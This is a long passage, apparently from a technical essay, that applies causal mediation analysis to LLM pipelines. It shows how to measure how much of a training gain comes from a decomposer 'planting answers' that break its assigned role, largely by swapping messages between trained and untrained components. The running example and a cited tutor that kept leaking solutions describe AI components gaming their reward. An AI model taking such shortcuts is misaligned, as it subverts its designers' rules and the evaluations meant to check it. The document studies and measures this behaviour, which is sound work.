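The four scores divide the gain into three parts: 0.20 for better splitting, 0.30 for planted answers and −0.10 for the interaction. If we assign a fraction *k* of the interaction to the planted answers, their share is 0.30 − 0.10*k*. This is the pure effect when *k* is 0 and the total effect when *k* is 1. De Stavola (2014) explains in *Multiple Mediators* that the two standard ways of dividing an effect differ only in which path gets the interaction.

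Splitting the interaction equally gives the planted answers 0.25, which is their Shapley value and 62.5% of the gain. Treating the two paths alike is a convention, and nothing in the four runs supports it over another choice. For the 10 questions that either change alone would fix, the trained pipeline contains both changes, so rerunning these four combinations could not show that one change was the real cause.

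The order in which the decomposer learned the two skills seems a poor basis for dividing the gain between them. If saved versions of the decomposer show that it learned to plant answers first and to split questions later, the score would have risen by 0.30 and then by 0.10. Those increments describe this training run well, but another run could learn the skills in the opposite order and end with an identical decomposer. It would be odd to divide the gain differently for two identical systems.

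Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers should treat the interaction as information, although many regard it as a nuisance. This is good advice for pipelines, because a negative interaction means that part of the gain would survive the loss of either path, and a positive one may mean that two components have learned to rely on each other. The most useful report gives all four scores, so readers can calculate whichever share they need.

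Changes in points are clearer than percentages when one path raises the score and another lowers it. If planted answers raise the score by 0.20, training lowers it by 0.19 by making the splitting worse, and the two effects simply add, then the total gain is 0.01 and the shortcut's share of it is 2,000%.

### Longer chains

With three or more components, a single mediator may lie on several routes. Suppose a retriever sits between the decomposer and the solver. It fetches passages for the sub-questions, and the solver reads both the passages and the sub-questions. If training changes the decomposer and the retriever but leaves the solver alone, it can affect the answer by three routes:

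- training → sub-questions → answer
- training → passages → answer
- training → sub-questions → passages → answer

Pearl's 2001 paper works through a graph of this shape and isolates the longest route. We can't do that by holding the sub-questions or the passages constant, because both have to change along it. His solution is to control what each component *reads*:

1. The trained decomposer writes its sub-questions.
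2. The untrained retriever fetches passages for them.
3. The solver reads these passages together with the sub-questions that the *untrained* decomposer wrote.

The path-specific effect is the resulting score minus the score before training. Write Z(x) for the sub-questions from the decomposer at setting x, and W(z, x) for the passages that the retriever at setting x fetches for sub-questions z. If Y(z, w) is now the score when the solver reads z and w, the effect is the average over questions of

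Y(Z(0), W(Z(1), 0)) − Y(Z(0), W(Z(0), 0))

The evaluator chooses a set of arrows in the causal graph. Each component receives after-training values along the chosen arrows and before-training values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the score. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, describes it roughly as how much a change in the cause would change the effect if only a given path transmitted it.

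In step 3, the solver has to answer one set of sub-questions with passages fetched for another, which would never happen in normal use. A low score might mean that the route contributes little, or just that the passages and questions don't match. The definition is exact, but experiments can recover the effect only if further assumptions hold.

An evaluator rarely needs to know each path's share of the gain. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the pure effect of any chosen set of paths plus the total effect of all the remaining paths equals the whole effect. The evaluator can therefore put every path through the planted answers into one set, including any on which a planted name helps the retriever find the right page, and all other paths into a second set. The four-score method then works as before for any number of components.

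### Training that changes several things at once

A designer may want more than two groups, for example to get separate figures for planted answers, better splitting and a better solver. Three changes can be on or off in eight combinations, and the evaluator can add the changes in six orders, each of which may give different shares. There are also four interactions, one for each pair and one for all three. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines similar two-way and three-way interactions for a cause that acts through two mediators. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to group changes before measuring them.

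Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a formula for the loss from removing several components of a system together. It equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group. In the running example, removing better splitting alone loses 0.10 and removing planted answers alone loses 0.20, but removing both loses 0.40. The extra 0.10 is the interaction. It comes from questions that either change alone would fix, so the pipeline gets them wrong only when both are removed.

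These interactions can be large enough that removing some components does more damage than removing all of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier researchers had identified 26 of them as the circuit for the task with two names. Switching off those 26 lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, while switching off all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised that preference by 1.44 when the circuit was working but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was off, so no single number could describe their contribution.

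### Choosing the effect for the decision

The total indirect effect of planted answers is the relevant measure for deciding whether to remove them from a pipeline already in use, because everything else that training changed will stay in place. In the running example, removing them lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.40. Subtracting the pure indirect effect instead would give a predicted accuracy of 0.30, and a company relying on that figure might keep a shortcut it could have removed with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

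Even the total effect may not match the effect of a real filter, because it assumes planted answers return to their level before training. That level may not be zero, and it wasn't for Cao and colleagues' decomposer. A filter that removes every planted answer would also remove those present before training, so accuracy might end up below 0.40.

To measure the gain without any planted answers, the evaluator should apply the same filter to the untrained and trained pipelines. If the untrained one scores 0.18 with the filter and the trained one scores 0.37, the gain is 0.19. This is a *controlled direct effect*, which fixes the mediator at the same chosen value before and after training. Pearl recommends controlled effects for policies that set a variable to a particular value, as a filter that bans all planted answers does, and the pure direct effect for policies that stop a variable from responding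 to the cause.

Pure effects are usually more informative for judging what training taught the decomposer. It learned to split questions, which adds 0.20 alone, and to plant answers, which adds 0.30 alone. The total effect of splitting is only 0.10 because planted answers already fix half of the questions that splitting would fix. If another team plans to reuse the decomposer with a filter, 0.20 is a better estimate of the gain they will get.

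The exception is a skill that works only in combination with another. In GPT-2 small, nine heads that help the model notice a repeated name had pure effects close to zero. Only one of them ranked in the top 26 by pure effect, but all nine did by total effect. An evaluator who suspects that two components have learned to work together should compare their pure and total effects before deciding that either component learned nothing.

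A path-specific effect can also serve as a training target. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects that don't run through a variable it shouldn't exploit, such as a user's political beliefs. The reward calculation sets that variable to the value it would have had under a default action. For the decomposer, this would mean replacing its planted answers with what the untrained version would have written and then scoring the result, so planting an answer earns no reward.

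Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may still affect the protected variable as a side effect. Macina and colleagues' tutor likewise kept giving away solutions when it was no longer rewarded for doing so.

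## When experiments can recover the shares

Two of the four scores in the running example come from mixtures that nobody would deploy, each with only one of the two changes that training made. A doctor can never observe the equivalent in a patient, because the patient would have to be treated for one purpose and untreated for another. Statisticians therefore ask whether other data can replace the missing outcome. This is the problem of identification, which means determining whether the available data or experiments are enough to determine a causal quantity, and under which assumptions.

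An evaluator can often run the mixture and measure its score. This removes the need for some, but not all, of the assumptions made in human studies.

### Confounding

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them look causally related when they aren't, or more strongly related than they are. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, distinguishes confounding between cause and outcome, between cause and mediator, and between mediator and outcome. He compares two HIV drug regimens in Nigeria and examines how much of the difference in treatment failure arises because the regimens affect how reliably patients take their pills. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the regimens, so sicker patients may have received one of them more often.

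Random assignment would solve the first two problems but not the third. Patients would still decide how many pills to take, and whatever makes them miss doses might also harm their health in other ways. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a trial that randomly invited unemployed people to job-search workshops. The question was whether finding work explained any improvement in mental health. People who were less depressed at the start were probably more likely both to find work and to feel well later, so the analysis had to adjust for earlier depression. Researchers could in principle randomise the mediator as well, but Miles points out that this would hide the treatment's effect on the mediator, which they also want to know.

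These difficulties don't arise in a pipeline if the evaluator runs both versions on the same questions and inserts the messages. Each question is equally hard in every run, and the evaluator can still see how training affects messages by separately recording what each decomposer writes.

Confounding returns when an evaluator compares old logs, tests the two versions on different questions, or changes something else along with the weights, such as the prompt or the length limit on answers.

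### Inserted and natural messages

Mediation studies also assume *consistency*, meaning that if a person with treatment *a* happens to have mediator value *m*, the outcome is the same as it would be if somebody had set both. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, discuss a vaccine study in which the mediator is infection. Researchers could in principle set this mediator by deliberately infecting volunteers, but a measured dose in a clinic might not have the same effect as an infection caught in daily life.

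Consistency holds if a solver receives only text, because the same text gives it the same input whether a decomposer wrote it or an evaluator pasted it in. Medical treatments can't be reproduced this exactly. Consistency fails if anything else passes between the components, such as the decomposer's reasoning or a shared conversation history.

The evaluator can easily check whether the insertion procedure itself affects the answer by inserting the trained decomposer's own message the same way as any other message and rerunning the solver. If the average score changes by more than chance would explain, the procedure has an effect.

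Passing the check doesn't show that *edited* messages are safe. An edited list of sub-questions may be text that neither decomposer would write, so there is no natural case to compare it with. Human studies have a related requirement called positivity, where every relevant mediator value must have some chance of occurring in each treatment group. An evaluator can create any message, but the solver may still respond oddly to one unlike anything it saw in training.

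### Cross-world independence

The most controversial assumption concerns how a patient's outcome with treatment relates to the mediator value that patient would have had without it. Suppose perfect trials have established the average outcome for every combination of treatment and mediator, and how often the mediator takes each value without treatment. Researchers still couldn't work out the average of Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with treatment but with the mediator as it would have been without it. They would also need to know whether the people with a high mediator value *without* treatment are the same people who benefit from a high value *with* treatment, and they can't observe both facts in the same patient.

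Cross-world independence assumes that the two are unrelated, so Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) for every value m. Researchers can then combine the averages from the separate conditions:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ<sub>m</sub> E[Y | treated, M = m] × P(M = m | untreated)

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows how this can go wrong. Knee replacement may improve older people's lives partly by helping them walk faster. Suppose a gene damages natural knees, so carriers walk slowly without surgery. The gene doesn't affect artificial knees, but carriers heal badly, and surgery leaves them with scars that lower their quality of life. The people who would walk slowly without surgery are then also the people who would feel worse after it.

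The gene affects only walking in the untreated group and only scarring in the treated group. It therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group, and the usual checks would miss it. In simulations with values that Andrews and Didelez thought plausible, the formula was wrong by up to 0.04 for a yes-or-no outcome, which was almost 70% of the effect.

A "crossover trial without carryover effects", an idea that follows Robins and Greenland, would settle the matter. Researchers would observe a person with treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person without treatment. This is rarely possible with people, but an evaluator does it whenever they run a question through both versions of a pipeline from a clean start.

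The evaluator can also go further than the crossover trial by feeding the message from one run into the other. The evaluator can then measure Y(1, M(0)) directly, without assuming cross-world independence. If some property of the questions acted like the gene, the measured score would already include its influence.

Pearl's causal models imply cross-world independence because they treat each variable as a function of its inputs and its own independent source of chance. Critics have long objected that no experiment on people could verify this. For a pipeline, though, this assumption comes close to describing the software, since each component takes its inputs, draws some random numbers and returns an output.

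Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so the untrained decomposer may write different messages for the same question. The evaluator should sample several messages, run the solver on each and average the results. If the two components draw their random numbers separately, independence holds within each question, but it may not hold if the evaluator pools messages from different questions.

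### When a pipeline can't be rerun cleanly

Everything so far depends on each run starting from the same state, and many real pipelines make that difficult.

- **Shared memory and caches.** If the first run saves notes, the second may read them. In a chatbot with long-term memory, like those that Xiao and colleagues studied, a trained run that stored the right answer could help the untrained run after it. The evaluator has to restore the memory from a saved copy before every run, and clear any cache that reuses answers to similar requests.
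- **Live tools.** A search engine may return different pages an hour later, and a tool that edits files or places orders changes the conditions for the next run. Recording the tools' responses and replaying them helps, but a mixed pipeline may make a request that neither original pipeline made, and then there is no recording to replay.
- **Calls that nobody can repeat.** A provider may update or withdraw the model behind a component, or a company may have deleted the weights from before training. Logged messages can still stand in for the old decomposer, but only on the questions in the log.
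- **Shared weights.** The same model may play both the decomposer and the solver, so training one role also changes the other.

The measurement is still possible when the decomposer and solver share weights. The evaluator can load copies of the model from before and after training, then use the later copy as the decomposer and the earlier one as the solver. The score shows how much the new messages help the old solver. It doesn't show what training only the decomposer would have achieved, because training in both roles changed the weights they share.

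### The recanting witness

Ordinary experiments cannot recover some path-specific effects, even when nothing is confounded. Suppose that training changes only the decomposer in the earlier pipeline with a retriever. Isolating the effect through the passages means giving the retriever the new sub-questions and the solver the old ones, so the sub-questions need two values at once. Such a variable is called a *recanting witness*, after a witness who makes a statement and then takes it back. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when controlled experiments can recover effects like this.

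Steen and Vansteelandt give the theorem for graphs without hidden variables, in which each variable has its own independent source of chance. The effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. A variable is a recanting witness if the cause changes it directly and it affects the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one.

An example shows why the witness is a problem. Suppose the decomposer writes each list of sub-questions in either a formal or a plain style, the retriever fetches passages in the same style, and the solver succeeds only if the two styles match. The proportion of formal lists is 50% and the score is 100%, both before and after training.

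Suppose the solver gets the old sub-questions with passages fetched for the new ones. The score is 100% if training left the style of every list unchanged, because everything matches, and 0% if training switched the style of every list, because nothing does. Experiments that run one version at a time give the same averages in both cases, even if the experimenter also fixes the style of the sub-questions or the passages, because separate averages don't show which old list goes with which new list.

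An evaluator has both the old and new lists for every question. The retriever and the solver read the list through separate connections, so the evaluator can send the new list to one and the old list to the other. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns experiments that give each variable one value at a time. Farquhar and colleagues cite the same theorem to warn that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step, but they add that the further assumptions needed are available in simulated environments. A pipeline that an evaluator can copy and rerun is much like a simulated environment.

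Hidden common causes make the problem arise more often. Shpitser extended the theorem to graphs that contain them, and Steen and Vansteelandt explain that two variables influenced by the same unobserved factor can together serve as the witness. A cache that both the retriever and the solver read from could link them in this way, which is another reason to reset it.

### One message with two kinds of content

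Planted answers reintroduce the recanting witness problem in a form that is harder to avoid, because they reach the solver through the same connection as the better splitting. The evaluator therefore has to separate the two mediators within the text.

The first difficulty is matching the trained decomposer's sub-questions to the untrained one's. Suppose the trained decomposer writes the sub-question "Which counties lie near Pecos County, Texas?" Restoring only the planted content to its earlier value requires knowing what the untrained decomposer planted at the same point. If the untrained decomposer wrote two sub-questions and the trained one wrote four, there may be no such point. Any rule for matching them is partly arbitrary, and the shares may depend on the rule.

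Replacing every planted answer with a numbered reference avoids the matching, but it doesn't measure the indirect effect of planted answers. In a pipeline version of a small example from Miles, the decomposer plants an answer in 30% of questions both before and after training. The untrained solver ignores planted answers and gets everything wrong, while the trained solver copies them and gets those 30% right. The gain is 0.30, and a filter that removes planted answers eliminates all of it. Yet their indirect effect is zero, because training didn't change them.

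The filter's result is still useful because the whole gain depended on the decomposer breaking its role. But the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that training taught the decomposer to leak. Miles notes that the portion of an effect that such a block removes can reflect either mediation or interaction, and that the figure alone doesn't show which.

A second difficulty is that some sub-questions have no separate answer to remove. In "What is the population of Nepal?", "Nepal" can simply be replaced with "#1". But in "What is the population of the country whose flag isn't a rectangle?", the clue is also how the sub-question identifies the country, so rewriting it changes both variables.

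A decomposer may choose helpful steps because it has already solved the problem. Even if the evaluator removes every name the decomposer planted, the choice of steps still benefits from that solution. The rule in Cao and colleagues' prompt allows this benefit, because it restricts what the decomposer writes but doesn't forbid it to work out the answer. An evaluator who wanted to exclude the benefit would find the recanting witness inside the decomposer, because one hidden solution influences both the names and the steps and there are no separate connections to use.

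Matching and editing would be much easier if messages had one field for the wording of each sub-question and another for names. But the designer has to introduce this format before training, and it wouldn't show whether the decomposer had solved the problem first.

### Splitting the training instead of the message

Robins and Richardson suggested in 2010 that researchers could divide the *cause* into parts. To define *separable effects*, they assumed that a treatment has one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only outside it. Researchers can then produce the mixed outcome in an ordinary experiment by giving one component without the other. Nabi and Benkeser mention vaccines as a reasonable case, because one ingredient may produce immunity while another produces side effects.

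Robins and Richardson developed the theory with Shpitser in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020). The theory's main attraction is that future randomised trials could test its claims without anyone having to set the mediator. The paper also proves that the approach is closely tied to the older definitions under Pearl's kind of model, except when there is a recanting witness. A mixed message is such a case, so an evaluator can't assume that a separable effect equals the path-specific effect they started with.

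Nabi and Benkeser add that the method is only as credible as the account of the components. That account is weak for a pipeline trained on its final answers, because one reward adjusts one set of weights and no part of the procedure teaches splitting alone. A developer could build a training method with two separate components, but the results would then describe that method, not the training that produced the original gain.

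### Drawing the mediator at random

*Interventional effects* avoid the mixed outcome differently. Researchers imagine giving each person a random mediator value from the untreated group, usually from people with similar characteristics, instead of the value that person would have had without treatment. This doesn't require assuming cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez warn that the resulting direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, and Nabi and Benkeser doubt that doctors would ever assign mediators at random.

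Miles has a more basic objection: the indirect effect can be nonzero when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Here is a simplified version for a pipeline with 100 questions:

| Questions | Planted answer before training | Planted answer after training | Does a planted answer change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | No | Yes | No, the solver is always right |
| 50 hard | No | No | Yes, the solver is right only with one |

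Training plants answers only on questions where they make no difference, so their true indirect effect is zero on every question. Suppose the evaluator instead chooses at random which questions get a planted answer, at the overall post-training rate of 50%. On average, 25 of the hard questions get one, and the score rises from 50 to 75. The random assignment has created an effect of 25 percentage points, which is also the limit that Miles's counterexample approaches.

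In this table, drawing separately within the easy and hard questions would remove the false effect. Miles's theorem covers a harder case, in which the treatment changes the variable that distinguishes the groups. He shows that conditioning on that variable doesn't fix the measure.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued earlier that such cases would be "extremely unusual", because the people whose mediator changes would have to be completely different from the people whom the mediator affects. This is a fair point about effects that are entirely false. Miles replies that ruling out these cases requires a further assumption, and that the measure can have the wrong sign even under one version of that assumption. A partial mismatch also seems quite likely in a pipeline, since a decomposer may find it easiest to plant answers on questions the solver could have answered anyway. An evaluator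 who can insert each question's own message has little reason to accept this risk.

### Bounds when only averages survive

If the old decomposer is gone and only its leak rate is known, the evaluator can still calculate a range. Suppose the decomposer planted answers in 20 of 100 questions, but nobody recorded which ones. With everything else kept as it was after training, the pipeline answers 40 questions correctly when none has a planted answer and 90 when all do.

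Of the 80 questions without old planted answers, at least 80 + 40 − 100 = 20 and at most 40 are among the 40 that are correct without them. Of the 20 questions with old planted answers, at least 10 and at most 20 are among the 90 that are correct with them. The missing score, Y(1, M(0)), is therefore between 0.30 and 0.60. Cross-world independence would make it exactly 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50.

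If training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.70, the total indirect effect of the new planted answers is between 0.10 and 0.40, or 20% to 80% of the gain. This wide range shows how much the figure of 0.50 depended on an assumption. A milder assumption, that a planted answer never turns a right answer wrong, raises the lowest possible score to 0.40 and narrows the share to between 20% and 60%.

The ranges are often wide. In one of Andrews and Didelez's simulations, the bounds on the direct effect were −0.424 and 0.566. They still recommend reporting bounds where possible, and I see no better option for an evaluator who has only averages.

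Nabi and Benkeser's own proposal, from September 2026, replaces the missing mediator value with a *susceptibility marker*, a property that exists before treatment and determines what the mediator would be. In one of their examples, the treatment is a programme to chlorinate drinking water, the mediator is contamination at the tap, and the marker is a source of contamination upstream. Suppose that households without such a source never have contaminated water, and households with one always do unless the water is chlorinated. The marker then equals M(0), and the mixed outcome becomes a weighted average of ordinary outcomes in the two groups of households.

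They don't claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings, and the conditions fit learned leaks badly. A marker that reveals what the *untrained* decomposer would have done works only if training can remove planted answers but not add them. A second version allows training to add them, but its marker reveals what the *trained* decomposer would do, which an evaluator can usually find out by running that decomposer.

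### A theorem about attribution in long pipelines

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, contains a theorem that, if correct, would limit any method for tracing answers through a long pipeline. The theorem covers pipelines with *k* stages, each of which retrieves documents and then generates a claim. The model may draw the claim from the documents, or produce it from memory and cite the documents afterwards. If the model does the latter at a rate of up to ε per stage, then by the theorem any attribution method has an expected error of at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup> on some pipeline. For five stages and ε = 0.10, that is 41%.

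In the proof's worst case, retrieved and remembered claims have identical distributions, so no method can tell them apart from the outputs. The proof then calculates the chance that the method gets *at least one* stage wrong, but the theorem defines error as the *fraction* of the attribution graph that is wrong. A method that always answers "retrieved" would get about 10% of stages wrong on average, whether the pipeline had five stages or fifty. The claimed growth with depth therefore doesn't hold under the theorem's definition of error.

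The theorem is also meant to cover methods that can inspect the model's weights and activations. The proof for these methods consists of an assertion that the two kinds of generation are too intertwined to separate and a reference to a counting argument that it doesn't include. The only intervention the proof covers is including or removing the documents. Replacing them with documents that state something different, as Cao and colleagues did with their altered passages, could separate the two cases if the evaluator can replay the same run with the same random numbers.

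If a model would give the same answer from its documents and from memory, an evaluator can't tell from the answer alone which it used, even in a single-stage pipeline. A longer pipeline also has more chances to make a mistake. An evaluator can still divide a gain into legitimate and shortcut shares by inserting messages, because that method doesn't depend on inferring a claim's source from its wording.

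A sounder result in the same thesis is that no single continuous score can show the quality of each of two or more stages, because different combinations of stage quality must sometimes produce the same score. Guo tested this on 500 questions with a standard automatic measure of whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text. The measure fell by 19.3% when Guo degraded the retrieval and by 15.9% when a weaker model wrote the answers, so a low value didn't show which component was at fault.

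## Intervening on the messages between components

An evaluator who can rerun a pipeline can measure what a message contributes by replacing it with a message that another version of the sender wrote for the same question.

### The basic swap

1. Run the untrained pipeline on every test question and store each message, along with anything else the solver received. Do the same with the trained pipeline.
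2. Give the untrained solver the trained decomposer's messages, matched question by question, and give the trained solver the untrained decomposer's messages.
3. Rerun everything after the swapped message, including retrievers and tools, because reusing an old output would block part of the message's effect.
4. Average over several reruns and compare the scores of all four combinations.

An invented pipeline in which training changed both components might answer these percentages of questions correctly:

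| | Untrained decomposer's messages | Trained decomposer's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 20 | 48 |
| Trained solver | 16 | 60 |

The trained messages add 28 points with the untrained solver (their pure indirect effect) and 44 points with the trained solver (their total indirect effect). The total indirect effect exceeds the overall 40-point gain because training made the solver slightly worse at handling the old messages.

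Neither figure separates legitimate from shortcut gains, so the evaluator also has to rerun the trained solver on trained messages with the planted answers edited out.

Both sides of every comparison should come from reruns, not from the original logs. Shah (2026) explains why in *Causal Agent Replay*, which describes a tool for finding the step that made an agent fail. The tool's simplest intervention resamples one step from the same model and changes nothing else. But all later steps run again too, so resampling an irrelevant early step can rescue a failed run by giving the agent another chance at the decision that mattered. If an agent fails 30% of the time and an evaluator reruns only its failures from the beginning, about 70% of those reruns may succeed even if the evaluator's change has no effect.

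Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most likely words, doesn't remove this noise. Shah notes that hosted models still vary because of rounding and the way servers batch requests, though a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed gave identical outputs when rerun.

The number of reruns needed depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measured the worth of individual messages in teams of AI agents by returning to a recorded point, replacing one message and running the rest of the team to the end. In a two-agent team, a ranking of alternative messages from four reruns each had a correlation of 0.69 with one from 16 reruns. Two separate rankings from 16 reruns correlated at only 0.73, so four reruns were nearly as good. A model trained to predict the messages' worth reached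 only 0.29, which supports rerunning the team instead of relying on predictions. An evaluator who only needs the average over a large test can use fewer reruns per test question.

### Parallel and crossover designs

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposed two designs for human experiments in which researchers can set the mediator directly.

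The *parallel design* splits participants into two experiments. Researchers randomise only the treatment in one, and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. This gives the average outcome for each combination of treatment and mediator, but researchers can calculate the indirect effect from these results only if the treatment and mediator don't interact for *any* participant.

Imai and colleagues use an invented population to show how badly this can fail, and their example translates easily to a pipeline. Suppose a trained solver needs formal sub-questions on half the test and plain ones on the other half. The trained decomposer always uses the right style and the untrained one always uses the wrong style, so the trained solver gets everything right with the trained messages and everything wrong with the untrained ones. But in an experiment that assigns styles at random, formal and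 plain sub-questions do equally well on average. If the untrained solver needs the opposite style on each question, the parallel design's formula gives an indirect effect of zero when the true effect is 100 points.

In the *crossover design*, each participant goes through both conditions. Researchers record the mediator and the outcome in the first period. They then switch the participant to the other condition while holding the mediator at the value they recorded. A pipeline can do this in either order:

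- Start with the untrained pipeline, keep its message and switch to the trained solver. This gives the score needed for the total indirect effect.
- Start with the trained pipeline, keep its message and switch to the untrained solver. This gives the score needed for the pure indirect effect.

The message swap is a crossover experiment. When the subjects are people, this design requires consistency and no carry-over, meaning that the first period must not affect the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers the design for surveys in which people choose between profiles with varied attributes. It calls the no-carry-over assumption strong when a person does all the tasks in one sitting, and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, which costs more.

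Software needs no such delay, because the evaluator can restore a clean copy between runs. The evaluator can also run every question in both orders, whereas a person can be tested in only one. This lets the evaluator measure the effect for each question as well as the average.

Imai and colleagues recommend a check for carry-over that can also be applied to pipelines. In their check, the experimenter leaves the mediator unset for some participants in the second period, and their results should match those of people who had that condition first. For a pipeline, the check compares the score of the untrained pipeline, run immediately after the trained one, with that of a fresh copy. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests that the reset did not clear a cache or memory.

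Sometimes the evaluator can't edit messages, perhaps because a provider runs the whole pipeline, and can only add an instruction such as "do not name answers". Imai and colleagues analyse such weak manipulations, which they call encouragements. An encouragement reveals the indirect effect only for cases in which it changes the mediator, and only if it affects the outcome solely through the mediator. The second condition is hard to meet here, since an extra instruction may also change how the decomposer splits the question.

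### Other messages to insert

Changing what the evaluator inserts, or which component receives it, changes what the experiment measures.

| What the evaluator changes | What the change in score measures |
|---|---|
| Use a message written for another question | How much the receiver depends on content specific to this question |
| Replace the planted answers | How much the score depends on them |
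| Paraphrase the message | How much the score depends on exact wording, including any hidden code |
| Insert an ideal message | How much the pipeline could gain if the sender did its job perfectly |
| Keep the message but change the receiver | Whether the message helps only the component that trained with it |

Swapping in a message from another question is useful only if the receiver also sees the original question, because a solver that sees only the sub-questions would answer the wrong question.

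A message can also affect a model just by being in the prompt. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small language models play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without messages, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each player sent a one-sentence message before every round, the rate fell to 18.9%. The content of the messages might explain the fall, but adding any other text to the prompt might have had the same effect.

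To separate these explanations, Lorè and colleagues replayed fixed game histories and changed only the latest message. They tested the effect of content by comparing the partner's real message with unrelated text in the same format, and the effect of attribution by comparing that unrelated text with and without the partner's label. They also swapped the names on the two players' messages to test the effect of the apparent source. For a solver, the equivalent of the unrelated text would be a correctly numbered list of irrelevant sub-questions.

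Ideal messages need more care than they usually get. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to write several minimally edited corrections of a step, and holds the step responsible if at least one turns failure into success. If each correction had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, five attempts would implicate 41% of irrelevant steps. When no program can execute the later steps, the method predicts them, so it doesn't test the real components.

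Whoever writes the ideal message may also include the answer in it. For example, a strong model that has read the passages could easily write "What is the population of Nepal?" as its correction. The evaluator should therefore apply the decomposer's rule to ideal messages too.

### A customer-service agent with four components

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, used ideal messages to diagnose a customer-service agent and then tried to repair it. The agent's query rewriter clarifies the customer's request, its planner identifies the intent, its router chooses which tool to call, and its response generator writes the reply. They took the tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer conversations, and studied only the agent's first action.

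Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an ideal output for each component. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how far each real output fell short, with a severity from 0 to 0.99. The failure index adds these ratings up:

F = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log(1 − severity<sub>i</sub>)

Lower is better. When the agent chose the correct first tool, F averaged 1.87, and when it didn't, 4.69.

For the diagnosis, Yoon and Kim took 500 retail tasks, replaced one component's output with the ideal one and reran the later components. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent's model, replacing the router's output lowered F by 1.018, compared with 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the response generator and 0.357 for the query rewriter. The router also had the largest effect with two other models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32b, and on 37 airline tasks.

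They measured a component's indirect effect by giving it ideal input and comparing two versions of the run. In the *refresh* version, the component runs again on the better input. In the *freeze* version, it keeps the output it wrote for the original input. Later components rerun in both versions, and the indirect effect is the difference in failure, F(refresh) − F(freeze). This is a total indirect effect because everything before the component is at its improved setting in both versions. The effect averaged −1.014 at the router, so letting the router respond to better input reduced failure on average.

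The repair was to add five correction examples to one component's prompt, each showing an input, a wrong output and the right output. A positive number here means that the agent got worse:

| Agent's model | Test tasks | Change in F, examples at router | Change in F, examples at query rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 111 | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | −0.013 | −0.402 |

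For gpt-4o-mini, the harm at the router (p = 0.036) and the difference between the two locations (p = 0.008) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the improvement at the query rewriter alone did not (p = 0.086). For Llama 4 Scout, examples at the router did no harm, and the difference between locations wasn't significant.

Inserting the ideal action at the router lowered F by 2.007 for gpt-4o-mini, far more than any other repair. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference. The router caused the most failures but was the worst place to add examples, a result Yoon and Kim call the Diagnostic Paradox.

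### Did the components adapt to each other's mistakes?

Yoon and Kim suggest that each component adapts to the usual output of the components before it, including their errors. Correcting an error can then do harm, because later components have learned to work around it. They call this a "Linguistic Contract". For example, the router often gave descriptive product names where the tool needed catalogue numbers, and they think the response generator had come to depend on outputs like these.

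Their main evidence is how often the indirect effect at the router was below −0.05, which they treat as a sign of adaptation. This happened in 98.2% of tasks for gpt-4o-mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, the two models that the correction examples harmed. It never happened for Llama 4 Scout, which the examples didn't harm.

This is weak support. A negative effect means that the router did better when rerun on better input, which is what any working router should do. The failure index also includes the severity of the component under test. The response generator has no later component that could adapt to it, yet it passed the same threshold in 492 of 500 tasks.

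The same feature inflates the benefit of ideal messages. If the judge rates the ideal output as perfect, replacing a router output of severity 0.95 lowers F by about 3.0 even if the customer's reply stays the same. An evaluator should score only the final result, so an inserted message gets credit only for what it changes downstream.

Another, simpler explanation for the harm is that the examples made the router itself worse. The share of tasks where it chose the correct first tool fell from 37.8% to 33.3% for gpt-4o-mini and from 44.9% to 24.5% for Qwen3-32b. The examples given to the Qwen3-32b router corrected gpt-4o-mini's mistakes, so they may have been poorly suited to it. If adaptation were the main problem, giving the response generator the ideal action should also have hurt performance, but it produced the largest improvement.

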